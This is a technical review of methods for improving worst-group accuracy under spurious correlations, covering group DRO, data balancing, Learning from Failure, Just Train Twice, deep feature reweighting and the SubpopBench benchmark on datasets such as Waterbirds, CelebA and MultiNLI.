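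| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 | 50 random settings of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, five runs each | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | 9.5 | 16 random settings of learning rate and batch size; also step size for group DRO | Worst-group test accuracy |
| *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* | 76.6% | 79.7% | 3.1 | Three runs | End of training |
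| *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* | 74.9% | 82.2% | 7.3 | Manual tuning, including weight decay and step size | Worst-group and average validation accuracy |

Between 1.6 and 9.5 points (6% to 34%) of the original 27.7-point gain remain. The 1.6-point gain is indistinguishable from zero because group DRO's score in that experiment had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five runs.

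The gap shrank for different reasons in the two larger studies. In Idrissi's study, ERM scored 21.8 points higher than in the original search, and group DRO scored 4.3 points lower. In Yang's, ERM gained only 5.4 points, while group DRO lost 12.8. Yang's team tuned learning rate and batch size for its image networks but not weight decay. Its group DRO score of 78.6% is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa's team got with the default weight decay, so Yang's comparison may understate what group DRO can do. Yang's team chose models by their test accuracy, which should have raised the scores, so the selection rule cannot explain why they were low.

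The ERM model that scored 85.5% was trained with unusual settings. It used batches of four images and ran for about 257 epochs, or roughly 309,000 updates. Yang's team trained for 5,000 updates with batches of at least 64, and Sagawa's team always used batches of 128. Small batches make each update noisier, which can act as regularization, but Idrissi's team did not vary batch size alone, so the cause of the high score remains uncertain. The fifth-best of the 50 ERM settings scored 79.4%, so a researcher who tried only a few could easily report a much weaker baseline without doing anything unusual.

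Recent papers still use weaker or older comparisons. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* copies the Waterbirds and CelebA scores for group DRO from the 2019 paper instead of retraining the method. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) trains with the settings most common in earlier work and does no tuning or early stopping, in order to show that its gains come from its choice of training images. This is a reasonable control for that purpose, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain against an ERM model as well tuned as Idrissi's.

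### Discarding or reweighting the data

A simpler way to use the group labels that group DRO needs is to balance the training data. The 2019 paper tested one version, drawing each group equally often during training. This method reached 88.0% in the same search that gave ERM 63.7% and group DRO 91.4%, so balancing alone gave 24.3 of the 27.7 points that group DRO gained over ERM. The changing weights may not explain even the remaining 3.4 points, because group DRO also used the group adjustment, which had added 5.9 points in the separate test with a strong penalty.

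Idrissi and colleagues extended this comparison by testing several ways of balancing the data against ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice on four datasets. Group subsampling discards images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Group reweighting keeps all the images but draws each group equally often. They also tried balancing only the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, which does not require group labels in training. All the methods used group labels in the validation set.

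| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
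| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

A network trained on 224 images has the highest Waterbirds score in the table. Group DRO has the best average, 1.7 points above group subsampling, but only because of its MultiNLI score. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Among the three methods that used group labels in training, differences were statistically significant only on MultiNLI.

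On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues found that reweighting by group reached 86.9%, 8.3 points above group DRO. Resampling by group, which aims at the same balance, reached only 77.7%. This 9-point difference between two ways of balancing the same groups suggests that small differences in Waterbirds scores are weak evidence of which method is better.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain why discarding 95% of the data helps in the case of linear classifiers that separate the training points with the widest possible margin. The position of such a classifier depends only on the points closest to the boundary. These are the extreme members of each group, and they usually lie further from the group's mean when the group is larger. If a feature follows a normal distribution, the highest of 56 values typically lies a little over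 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 3,498 a little over 3.5. The large groups therefore push the boundary further, tilting it toward the spurious feature. Cutting all groups to the same size removes this imbalance.

The theory predicts no such benefit when a feature has hard limits, as in a uniform distribution, because extra examples add almost nothing at the extremes. The main features of a network trained on Waterbirds do have tails. Chaudhuri and colleagues also found that retraining only the final layer of that network on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88%. They say only that the effect they describe might contribute to the success of subsampling.

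The same picture explains why reweighting needs more regularization than subsampling. Reweighting changes how much the extreme points count but keeps them all in the training set, so a linear model trained for long enough without regularization ends up with the same boundary as it would without reweighting. Subsampling removes many of those points. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, group reweighting lost 12 points on average over the four datasets, group DRO lost 10.3 and group subsampling lost 1.5.

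### MultiNLI and CivilComments

Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the training set, 76% of the pairs with one of these words are contradictions, compared with 30% of the others. The smallest of the six groups contains the 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence has a negation word but follows from the first.

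Group DRO beat ERM here by 9 to 12 points in all three searches, with worst-group accuracy of 77.7% in the original, 78.0% in Idrissi's and 76.0% in Yang's. Regularization mattered here too. Sagawa's team found that a stronger penalty did not help BERT, the language model they used, but stopping after 3 epochs instead of 20 raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

Its lead over the best alternative is less consistent. The next best method in Idrissi's comparison was group reweighting, at 69.6%. Yang's team tested more methods, and one that blends training examples from different groups reached 73.3%, while plain resampling reached 72.3%.

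Idrissi's team conjectured that balancing is too strong a correction for this dataset. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a model has to learn other features to do well. Balancing removes the correlation entirely, but subsampling also discards most of the data, and reweighting with early stopping has a similar effect. Group DRO can correct a mild correlation without losing as much. As evidence, the team offers one sentence pair, which they describe as cherry-picked.

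The share of data discarded cannot be the whole explanation. Group subsampling keeps 4.4% of MultiNLI and 4.7% of Waterbirds, yet it did well on Waterbirds. Perhaps a language model needs far more examples to learn how sentences relate than an image network needs to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

CivilComments also poses a difficulty for the conjecture. The task is to recognize toxic comments from online forums, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The correlation is again mild, with 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity being toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. But balancing did at least as well as group DRO. In Idrissi's comparison, group reweighting scored 72.0% and group DRO 69.9%, and in Yang's, resampling scored 73.3% and group DRO 70.6%.

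Only 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic, whereas the three classes in MultiNLI are the same size. Balancing the groups in CivilComments therefore also corrects the shortage of toxic examples. This may explain why balancing helps less in MultiNLI, but neither paper tested this explanation.

Group DRO could also do better than fixed weights for a theoretical reason. Sagawa and colleagues proved that in the convex case some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights means solving the group DRO problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Weighting groups by inverse size is a guess that can be wrong when a small group is easy to learn or a large one is hard. In their MultiNLI experiment, sampling every group equally often scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, apparently because it emphasized the rare group too much and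 the others too little.

### The remaining case for group DRO

The Waterbirds results do not justify preferring group DRO to balancing the data, and group DRO shows little or no advantage there over a well-tuned ERM model. Its repeated success on MultiNLI is better evidence, but MultiNLI is one dataset, and because the reason for the success is uncertain, it is hard to predict on which other datasets group DRO would succeed.

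The paper's claim about regularization has held up better than its Waterbirds scores. Idrissi's best group DRO model for Waterbirds used a weight decay of 1 and stopped training after six epochs, much as the 2019 paper recommends. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which adapts the method to language models that produce structured output, still treats weight decay as contributing to the method's robustness. It also recommends a period of ordinary training before reweighting begins, since a group's loss may at first be high only because the model has not learned much yet.

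Group DRO may also work when the groups are numerous or only roughly right. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained with these groups had a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Subsampling would probably do badly here, because it would have to cut all 64 groups to the size of the smallest, but the paper did not test it.

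When there are a few well-defined groups, subsampling is a more sensible first choice than group DRO. In Idrissi's experiments, it took about 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO, and its results depended much less on finding the right regularization.

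## CelebA and methods said to need no group labels

CelebA's portraits come with 40 annotated attributes. The usual debiasing task treats blond hair as the label and gender, which annotators recorded as male or female, as the spurious attribute. Nobody composed these images to create a correlation, as the builders of Waterbirds did, and the validation and test sets are about as skewed as the training set. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, list the size of each group:

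| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Men, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In the training set, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. Gender alone is a poor guide to the label. A classifier that labeled every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on 55% of the training images, while one that always answered "not blond" would be right on 85%. Gender is more useful when the hair color is unclear, because "not blond" is a much safer guess for a man than for a woman. Blond men are therefore at a disadvantage both because blond is the rarer label and because few men are blond.

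### The sampling error of a worst-group score

The worst group is usually the blond men, so a CelebA score typically rests on 180 test images. Each image is worth 0.56 points. If a model's true accuracy on such images is *p*, the standard error of the accuracy measured on *n* of them is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{180}} \approx 0.030$$

A score of 80% therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. The same score on one of Waterbirds' smallest test groups, which have 642 images each, would have a standard error of 1.6 points.

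Averaging over several training runs does not remove this error, because every run is tested on the same 180 men. If two methods made independent mistakes, their scores would have to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level. In practice they probably fail on some of the same portraits, which makes the required difference smaller, but calculating how much smaller requires the individual predictions. The validation set has just 182 blond men, so when many settings are compared on it, the best one may lead partly by luck.

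### Learning from Failure

Two popular methods avoid group DRO's need for training group labels by using one model's mistakes to find the minority examples. The earlier one, Learning from Failure (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), is based on an observation about which features networks learn first.

They used a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colors, in which 99% of the training images had the usual color for their digit. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images without this correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without it. When they trained a network to name the color instead, it scored 99.97%, so the correlation with the digit did almost no harm. A spurious attribute hurt only when it was easier to learn than the intended feature. In those cases, the network first learned the examples that agreed with the spurious attribute,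 while its loss on the exceptions initially rose. A high loss early in training therefore suggests that an example is an exception.

LfF trains two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and one meant to be free of the bias:

1. Give both networks the same batch of training images.
2. Update the biased network with a loss that emphasizes the images it already gets right. This strengthens its early preference for the easy feature.
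3. Give each image a weight that is high if the biased network has a much larger loss on it than the other network.
4. Update the second network, counting each image according to its weight, and go on to the next batch.

The loss in step 2 multiplies the ordinary gradient for each image by *p^q*, where *p* is the probability that the biased network assigns to the correct label and *q* sets the strength of the effect. With *q* = 0.5, an image with *p* = 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence, and one with *p* = 0.04 keeps 20%. The weight in step 3 is:

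$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

Here ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the losses of the biased and the second network. If they are 2.0 and 0.5 for a blond man, his image gets a weight of 0.8. If they are 0.05 and 0.45 for a man who is not blond, his image gets a weight of 0.1.

The first network has to be deliberately biased. When Nam and colleagues trained it with the ordinary loss instead, the method's accuracy on their Colored MNIST fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as without debiasing. With the ordinary loss, the first network also learned something about the digits, so its mistakes identified the exceptions less clearly.

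"Learning from Failure" reports accuracy on CelebA's blond men and non-blond women, the two groups that go against the correlation. Its method, LfF, raised this accuracy from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. These figures average the two groups equally and are not worst-group accuracies, so a network that was right about 95% of the non-blond women and 10% of the blond men would also score 52.5%.

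### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simpler method, usually abbreviated JTT. It trains the two models one after the other and does not deliberately bias the first:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a small number of epochs, *T*.
2. Collect the training images that this model gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set in which each image in the error set appears λ_up times and every other image once.
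4. Train the final model on this set with ERM.

The method is sensitive to the choice of *T*. A model that trains for too long fits every image and leaves the error set empty, while one that stops too soon makes mistakes of all kinds. On Waterbirds, the final model did well when *T* was between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range.

On CelebA, JTT's error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of its roughly 14,000 images. Judging by the paper's figures, about three-quarters of the images were of blond women, because the first model had also misclassified nearly half of all blond women. JTT was therefore giving more weight to blond people in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the blond label is rare.

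Two tests on Waterbirds support the view that JTT works by changing the balance of the data. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the particular images hardly mattered. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set, which follow the spurious correlation but have the rarer label, lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

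The original CelebA comparison also included CVaR DRO, which repeatedly gives more weight to the training examples with the highest current loss. The last column below gives the scores when Liu and colleagues tuned the methods without validation group labels. They did not report this score for ERM or group DRO.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, tuned for worst group | Worst-group accuracy, tuned for average |
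|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.6% | 47.2% | – |
| CVaR DRO | 82.5% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 85.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 88.0% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% | – |

On CelebA, JTT closed 81% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, and it closed 75% on average over four datasets. It also lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 7.6 points. Answering "not blond" for every CelebA test image would give 86.7% accuracy, which is slightly below JTT's average and above LfF's.

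CVaR DRO did worse than JTT on CelebA partly because, even at its best setting, it gave extra weight to only 13% of the blond men. Keeping JTT's error set fixed also seems to help. On Waterbirds, a version of JTT that updated the set every 10 epochs scored 77.1%, compared with 86.7% for the standard version.

### How group labels return through model selection

JTT and LfF need no group labels for training, but their high scores in the table depend on group labels in the validation set. Without those labels, worst-group accuracy falls by 40.5 points for JTT and 52.8 for LfF. Both then score below the ERM baseline, although that comparison is unfair because Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy.

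The losses are so large because blond men make up 0.9% of the validation set. Raising accuracy on blond men by 34 points adds about 0.3 points to a model's average accuracy, while a one-point drop on people who are not blond subtracts about 0.85 points. Selection by average accuracy therefore rejects the models that JTT is meant to produce. Liu and colleagues found that selecting this way typically favors weaker regularization and longer training.

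Just Train Twice (JTT) states openly that validation group labels are essential, and it shows that a few can be enough. With one-twentieth of the CelebA validation set, or 993 images, JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%. That sample would contain about nine blond men, which can be enough to tell a setting that gets 40% of them right from one that gets 80%. The same reduction on Waterbirds lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 76.0%. Labeling can therefore take little work in some cases, but somebody still has to know that gender is the attribute to label in CelebA.

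Idrissi and colleagues gave ERM the same advantage when they searched over 50 settings per method. ERM then scored 79.7% on CelebA (standard deviation 3.7 points) and JTT scored 75.6% (standard deviation 7.7 points). This ERM score was 32.5 points above the ERM baseline in the JTT paper, nearly matching the 33.9-point gain that paper reported for JTT. The best ERM setting used a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand times the usual value, and stopped training after about 40 epochs.

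These scores don't establish that JTT is worse than ERM. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and JTT had six hyperparameters to tune in the same 50 trials, while ERM had four. JTT with λ_up = 1 is ERM, so JTT should never score much worse than ERM after a complete search, but the smallest value in this search was 4. The scores do remove the reason to expect a large benefit from JTT when group labels are available for validation.

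Removing those labels hurt JTT more than ERM. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM, to 57.9%, and by 19.7 points for JTT, to 54.4%. JTT went from leading ERM by 0.6 points to trailing it by 3.5 in the situation where a method without group labels would be most useful.

### Selecting by worst-class accuracy

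Yang and colleagues compared worst-class accuracy with other rules for deciding when to stop training without group labels. They measured how far worst-group accuracy at each rule's chosen stopping point fell below the best at any stopping point.

| Selection rule | Points lost on CelebA | Points lost on average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy (the mean over classes) | 4.4 | 2.7 |
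| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 15.0 |

The losses vary widely between models. On CelebA, the standard deviation is 6.3 points for worst-class accuracy and 12.0 for overall accuracy. The comparison also covers only the stopping point, whereas Idrissi's figures include the choice of hyperparameters.

Worst-class accuracy works on CelebA because the worst group belongs to the rarer and harder class. Blond people make up 15% of the images, and an ordinary network is less accurate on them than on everyone else, so selecting by worst-class accuracy favors models that classify more blond people correctly. A model can do this by predicting "blond" more readily in doubtful cases, which helps blond men as well as blond women. Blond men also count for more in worst-class accuracy than in overall accuracy, since they are 6% of the blond validation images.

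The rule still can't distinguish improvement among men from improvement among women. Suppose one model recognizes 92% of blond women and 40% of blond men, and another recognizes 88.5% and 88%. Their accuracies on the blond class as a whole are 88.9% and 88.5%. If both models are more accurate on people who are not blond, the rule selects the first model.

The overlap between class and group imbalance also makes simple class balancing a strong method on CelebA. Yang and colleagues used no group labels in training or validation and selected models by worst-class accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 57.6% for ERM, 53.0% for LfF, 48.3% for JTT, and 74.1% when training drew blond and non-blond people equally often. On Waterbirds, resampling by class gave 70.0%, hardly better than ERM's 69.1%, so class balancing doesn't help as much on every dataset with a rare class.

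### Recent methods without validation group labels

Two recent methods use no group labels, even for validation. One is Evidential Alignment, which retrains only the final layer of an ordinary network. Ye and colleagues report that it reaches 84.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. The method first trains the final layer to estimate its own uncertainty, then retrains it on half of the validation set, sampling the classes equally often and weighting misclassified images by their uncertainty. It uses the other half to select a model by worst-class accuracy.

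The paper says the weighting gives misclassified images more influence. But in its formula the uncertainty is at most 1 and correctly classified images always have a weight of 1, so a misclassified image can never have more weight than a correctly classified one. Class balancing may therefore account for a good part of the gain. In the paper's test on CelebA, class balancing alone helped somewhat, and adding the method's regularization terms helped more.

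*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports 86.1% for a method called neural classification trees. The method splits each class into images the current model gets right and images it gets wrong, then trains the model to predict both the class and the split. It can repeat this to make finer splits. On CelebA, the "hard" part of the blond class contained 73.3% of the blond men.

To choose hyperparameters and the number of splits, the method sorts the validation images into four groups by the class and split that the model predicts, then uses the lowest group accuracy as a stand-in for worst-group accuracy. This can fail if the minority examples are easy to learn, because they then never end up in the hard part. The stand-in can also fall faster than the true worst-group accuracy, which makes the method stop splitting too early. According to the paper, severe class imbalance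 could make both problems worse.

The difference between 84.4% and 86.1% is about three of the 180 blond men, which is weak evidence of which method is better. Both scores are 5 to 6 points above Idrissi's tuned ERM, which used validation group labels. That margin is encouraging, but much smaller than the gains of 37 and 46 points over the weaker ERM baselines in the two papers.

A claim that a method uses no group labels also needs checking against the original experiment. Ye and colleagues list LfF as needing no group labels in validation and report a CelebA score of 77.2%. That score comes from the JTT paper, where LfF used validation group labels. Without them, LfF scored 24.4%.

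### The ethical objection to CelebA

Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using CelebA for benchmarking. The task links hair color to a binary gender assigned by an outside annotator, and they believe this reinforces views of gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They object even though CelebA does well on their own tests of validity, because they treat acceptability as a separate question.

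The use of CelebA could be defended on the grounds that it penalizes models for relying on gender, and that measuring unequal accuracy requires some record of who belongs to which group. This is a good reason to study gender bias in systems that people use, but a weaker one for routinely testing general-purpose debiasing methods on the same annotations, since those tests could use a different spurious attribute. Both of the recent papers above still use CelebA.

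Choosing a replacement for CelebA by statistical similarity alone might not resolve the issue. Of the valid benchmarks that Bell and colleagues compared, CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, was the closest to CelebA in how much difficulty the spurious correlation adds. Ye and colleagues' version of CheXpert defines its groups by race and by the same male/female division that CelebA uses.

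## How method rankings change across twelve datasets

Class balancing helped much more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Finding out how common such differences are requires testing many methods on many datasets with the same code. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark collection called SubpopBench to do this.

### The design of SubpopBench

The 20 algorithms in SubpopBench are ERM, six methods for handling groups (including group DRO, LfF and JTT), three that look for features that work the same way across groups (including IRM), nine for rare classes, and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples.

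Its 12 datasets include Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. MetaShift is a small set of cat and dog photographs in which cats are more often indoors and dogs outdoors. NICO++ has 60 classes of objects, plants and animals in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. ImageNetBG pairs nine classes with new backgrounds at test time, and Living17 tests whether a model trained on some kinds of an animal recognizes other kinds. The remaining four are three sets of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and CXRMultisite) and one set of hospital notes (MIMICNotes).

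For each algorithm on each dataset, Yang's team tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, then retrained with the best one using three random seeds. They did this with group labels available in both training and validation, in validation only, and in neither, training more than 10,000 models in total.

When group labels are missing, methods that need them treat each class as a group. This makes some methods identical. LISA, for example, normally blends training examples from different groups, but without group labels it scores the same as Mixup on all 12 datasets.

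### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues divide an image *x* into core features, which determine the label *y*, and an attribute *a*, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Suppose a photograph from the cow and camel example is too blurred to show the animal but clearly shows grass. The core features carry no information, so their factor is 1. Grass appears in 95% of cow photographs and 50% of all photographs, so the attribute factor for "cow" is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Half of all photographs show cows, so the probability that this one does is 1 × 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95.

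The paper assumes that the core factor stays the same between training and testing, and defines four types of shift by what happens to the other two. One is the spurious correlation. In attribute imbalance, one value of the attribute is rare in training, as when few photographs of either animal show sand. In class imbalance, one label is rare. In attribute generalization, the test photographs have a background, such as snow, that never appeared in training. A dataset can have several types of shift at once.

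The table gives the lead of the best method over ERM in worst-group accuracy, in points:

| Dataset | Types of shift | Without group labels | With group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 16.5 | 27.8 |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| CheXpert | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 34.1 | 25.8 |
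| CivilComments | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| NICO++ | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalization | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | 1.4 | – |

These leads over ERM are somewhat inflated because they use the best of 16 or more competitors. The table omits the other three datasets because the paper's summary and detailed tables don't match for them. For Living17, the summary figures are average accuracies.

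Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but hardly at all with attribute imbalance or attribute generalization. The results without group labels fit this conclusion. With group labels, however, group DRO gained 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR, the two datasets whose only listed shift is attribute imbalance. The problem on these datasets seems to be a lack of group labels, since group DRO can already use them.

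ImageNetBG is also a weak test of many of the methods. It has no group labels and its nine classes are the same size, so a method that reweights classes has nothing to change. Three such methods therefore score the same as ERM, 76.8%, so their scores are little evidence of how they would handle new backgrounds if they had useful labels.

### Flips between datasets

Here are some of the worst-group accuracies when group labels were available throughout:

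| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 82.6% | 37.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 85.6% | 37.8% |
| LfF | 75.2% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 63.6% | 73.1% | 30.4% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| MMD | 83.9% | 24.4% | 54.5% | 69.1% | 85.9% | 40.7% |
| Focal loss | 71.6% | 59.1% | 62.0% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 36.7% |
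| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% | 69.6% | 68.5% | 85.4% | 23.7% |
| CRT | 79.7% | 87.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 84.1% | 43.3% |
| ReWeightCRT | 78.4% | 87.2% | 71.0% | 69.0% | 85.6% | 23.3% |

Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. CRT trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer on resampled training data. ReWeightCRT follows the same steps but uses reweighting instead of resampling.

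MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, has the largest reversal. It is level with the best methods on MetaShift and last of all on CelebA, 38 points below ERM. The method adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's features have different distributions in different groups. If *z* and *z′* are the features of two images from one group, *w* and *w′* those of two images from another, and *k* a measure of similarity, then:

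$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z, z') + \mathbb{E}\,k(w, w') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z, w)$$

This quantity is zero when images from different groups are, on average, as similar as images from the same group. On CelebA, the resulting model rarely predicted "blond". Its average and class-balanced accuracies imply that it classified about half of the blond people correctly, compared with about 91% for ERM. MetaShift would not reveal this fault because its two classes are nearly equal in size.

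Bell and colleagues used these results to measure how far pairs of datasets agree. For each pair, they calculated Pearson's correlation *r* between the methods' worst-group accuracies. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on one dataset are an increasing straight-line function of those on the other, and 0 means no linear relation. The detailed tables list only 19 of the 20 methods, so the correlations are uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval for *n* methods is:

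$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

| Pair of datasets | Correlation | 95% interval | Correlation after removing one method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.72 | 0.39 to 0.88 | 0.73 without MMD |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | 0.38 | −0.09 to 0.71 | 0.70 without MMD |
| Waterbirds and NICO++ | −0.15 | −0.57 to 0.33 | 0.18 without DFR |

Only the interval for CelebA and CivilComments excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats the methods as independent draws from a wider population, but many are variants of one another.

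Removing a single method can also change how closely the rankings on two datasets agree. Without MMD, the rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agree almost as well as those on CelebA and CivilComments. The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ disappears when DFR is removed.

Counting the pairs of methods that change order between two datasets is less sensitive to extreme scores than computing a correlation. The 19 methods make 171 pairs. Between Waterbirds and CelebA, 47 pairs change order, 14 of which involve MMD. Between Waterbirds and NICO++, 71 pairs change order, 90 keep it, and 10 are tied on one of the datasets. Unrelated rankings would reverse about as many pairs as they preserved, so Waterbirds and NICO++ agree slightly more than chance would predict, even though their correlation is negative.

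Bell and colleagues also found that method rankings differed between the datasets in WILDS, an earlier collection, but the published WILDS comparison covered only four methods. With four methods, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to almost 1.

### Deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds and NICO++

In the best-known ranking change, deep feature reweighting (DFR) is the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, as Bell and colleagues point out.

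Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced the method. It has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the ordinary, skewed training set.
2. Assemble a small set of held-out images in which every group is the same size.
3. Keep all the layers except the last as they are, and fit a new last layer to the balanced set by logistic regression.

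The layers before the last turn an image into a list of features *z*. For two classes, the last layer computes the probability of one of them as σ(*w*·*z* + *b*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Step 3 changes only *w* and *b*. In the balanced set, the background no longer predicts the label, so giving background features much weight would not improve the fit.

The method can work only if the network has learned the true features in step 1. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing networks birds on a plain gray background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds mixture had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the gray ones. When every training bird appeared on its matching background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on gray backgrounds scored 95.5% on the gray images, so the other two had learned to recognize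 the birds almost as well but were giving too much weight to the background.

Those networks had already learned features from ImageNet, so the researchers also trained small networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the easy digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature when the picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

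In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to features selected from all layers and obtained higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

SubpopBench results support the idea that poor worst-group accuracy often comes from the last layer. Yang and colleagues balanced the data for training either the last layer or the layers before it. Balancing for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance, but brought no gain under attribute imbalance. Balancing for the earlier layers raised it by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance and brought no gain elsewhere.

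This still leaves the poor result on NICO++, which looks different without group labels:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, groups balanced | 91.0% | 90.4% | 23.7% |
| ERM, same setting | 69.1% | 62.6% | 37.6% |
| DFR, classes balanced (no group labels) | 89.0% | 73.7% | 38.0% |
| ERM, same setting | 69.1% | 57.6% | 35.0% |

DFR ranks first on both Waterbirds and NICO++ when it has no group labels. More information about the groups apparently made it worse on NICO++.

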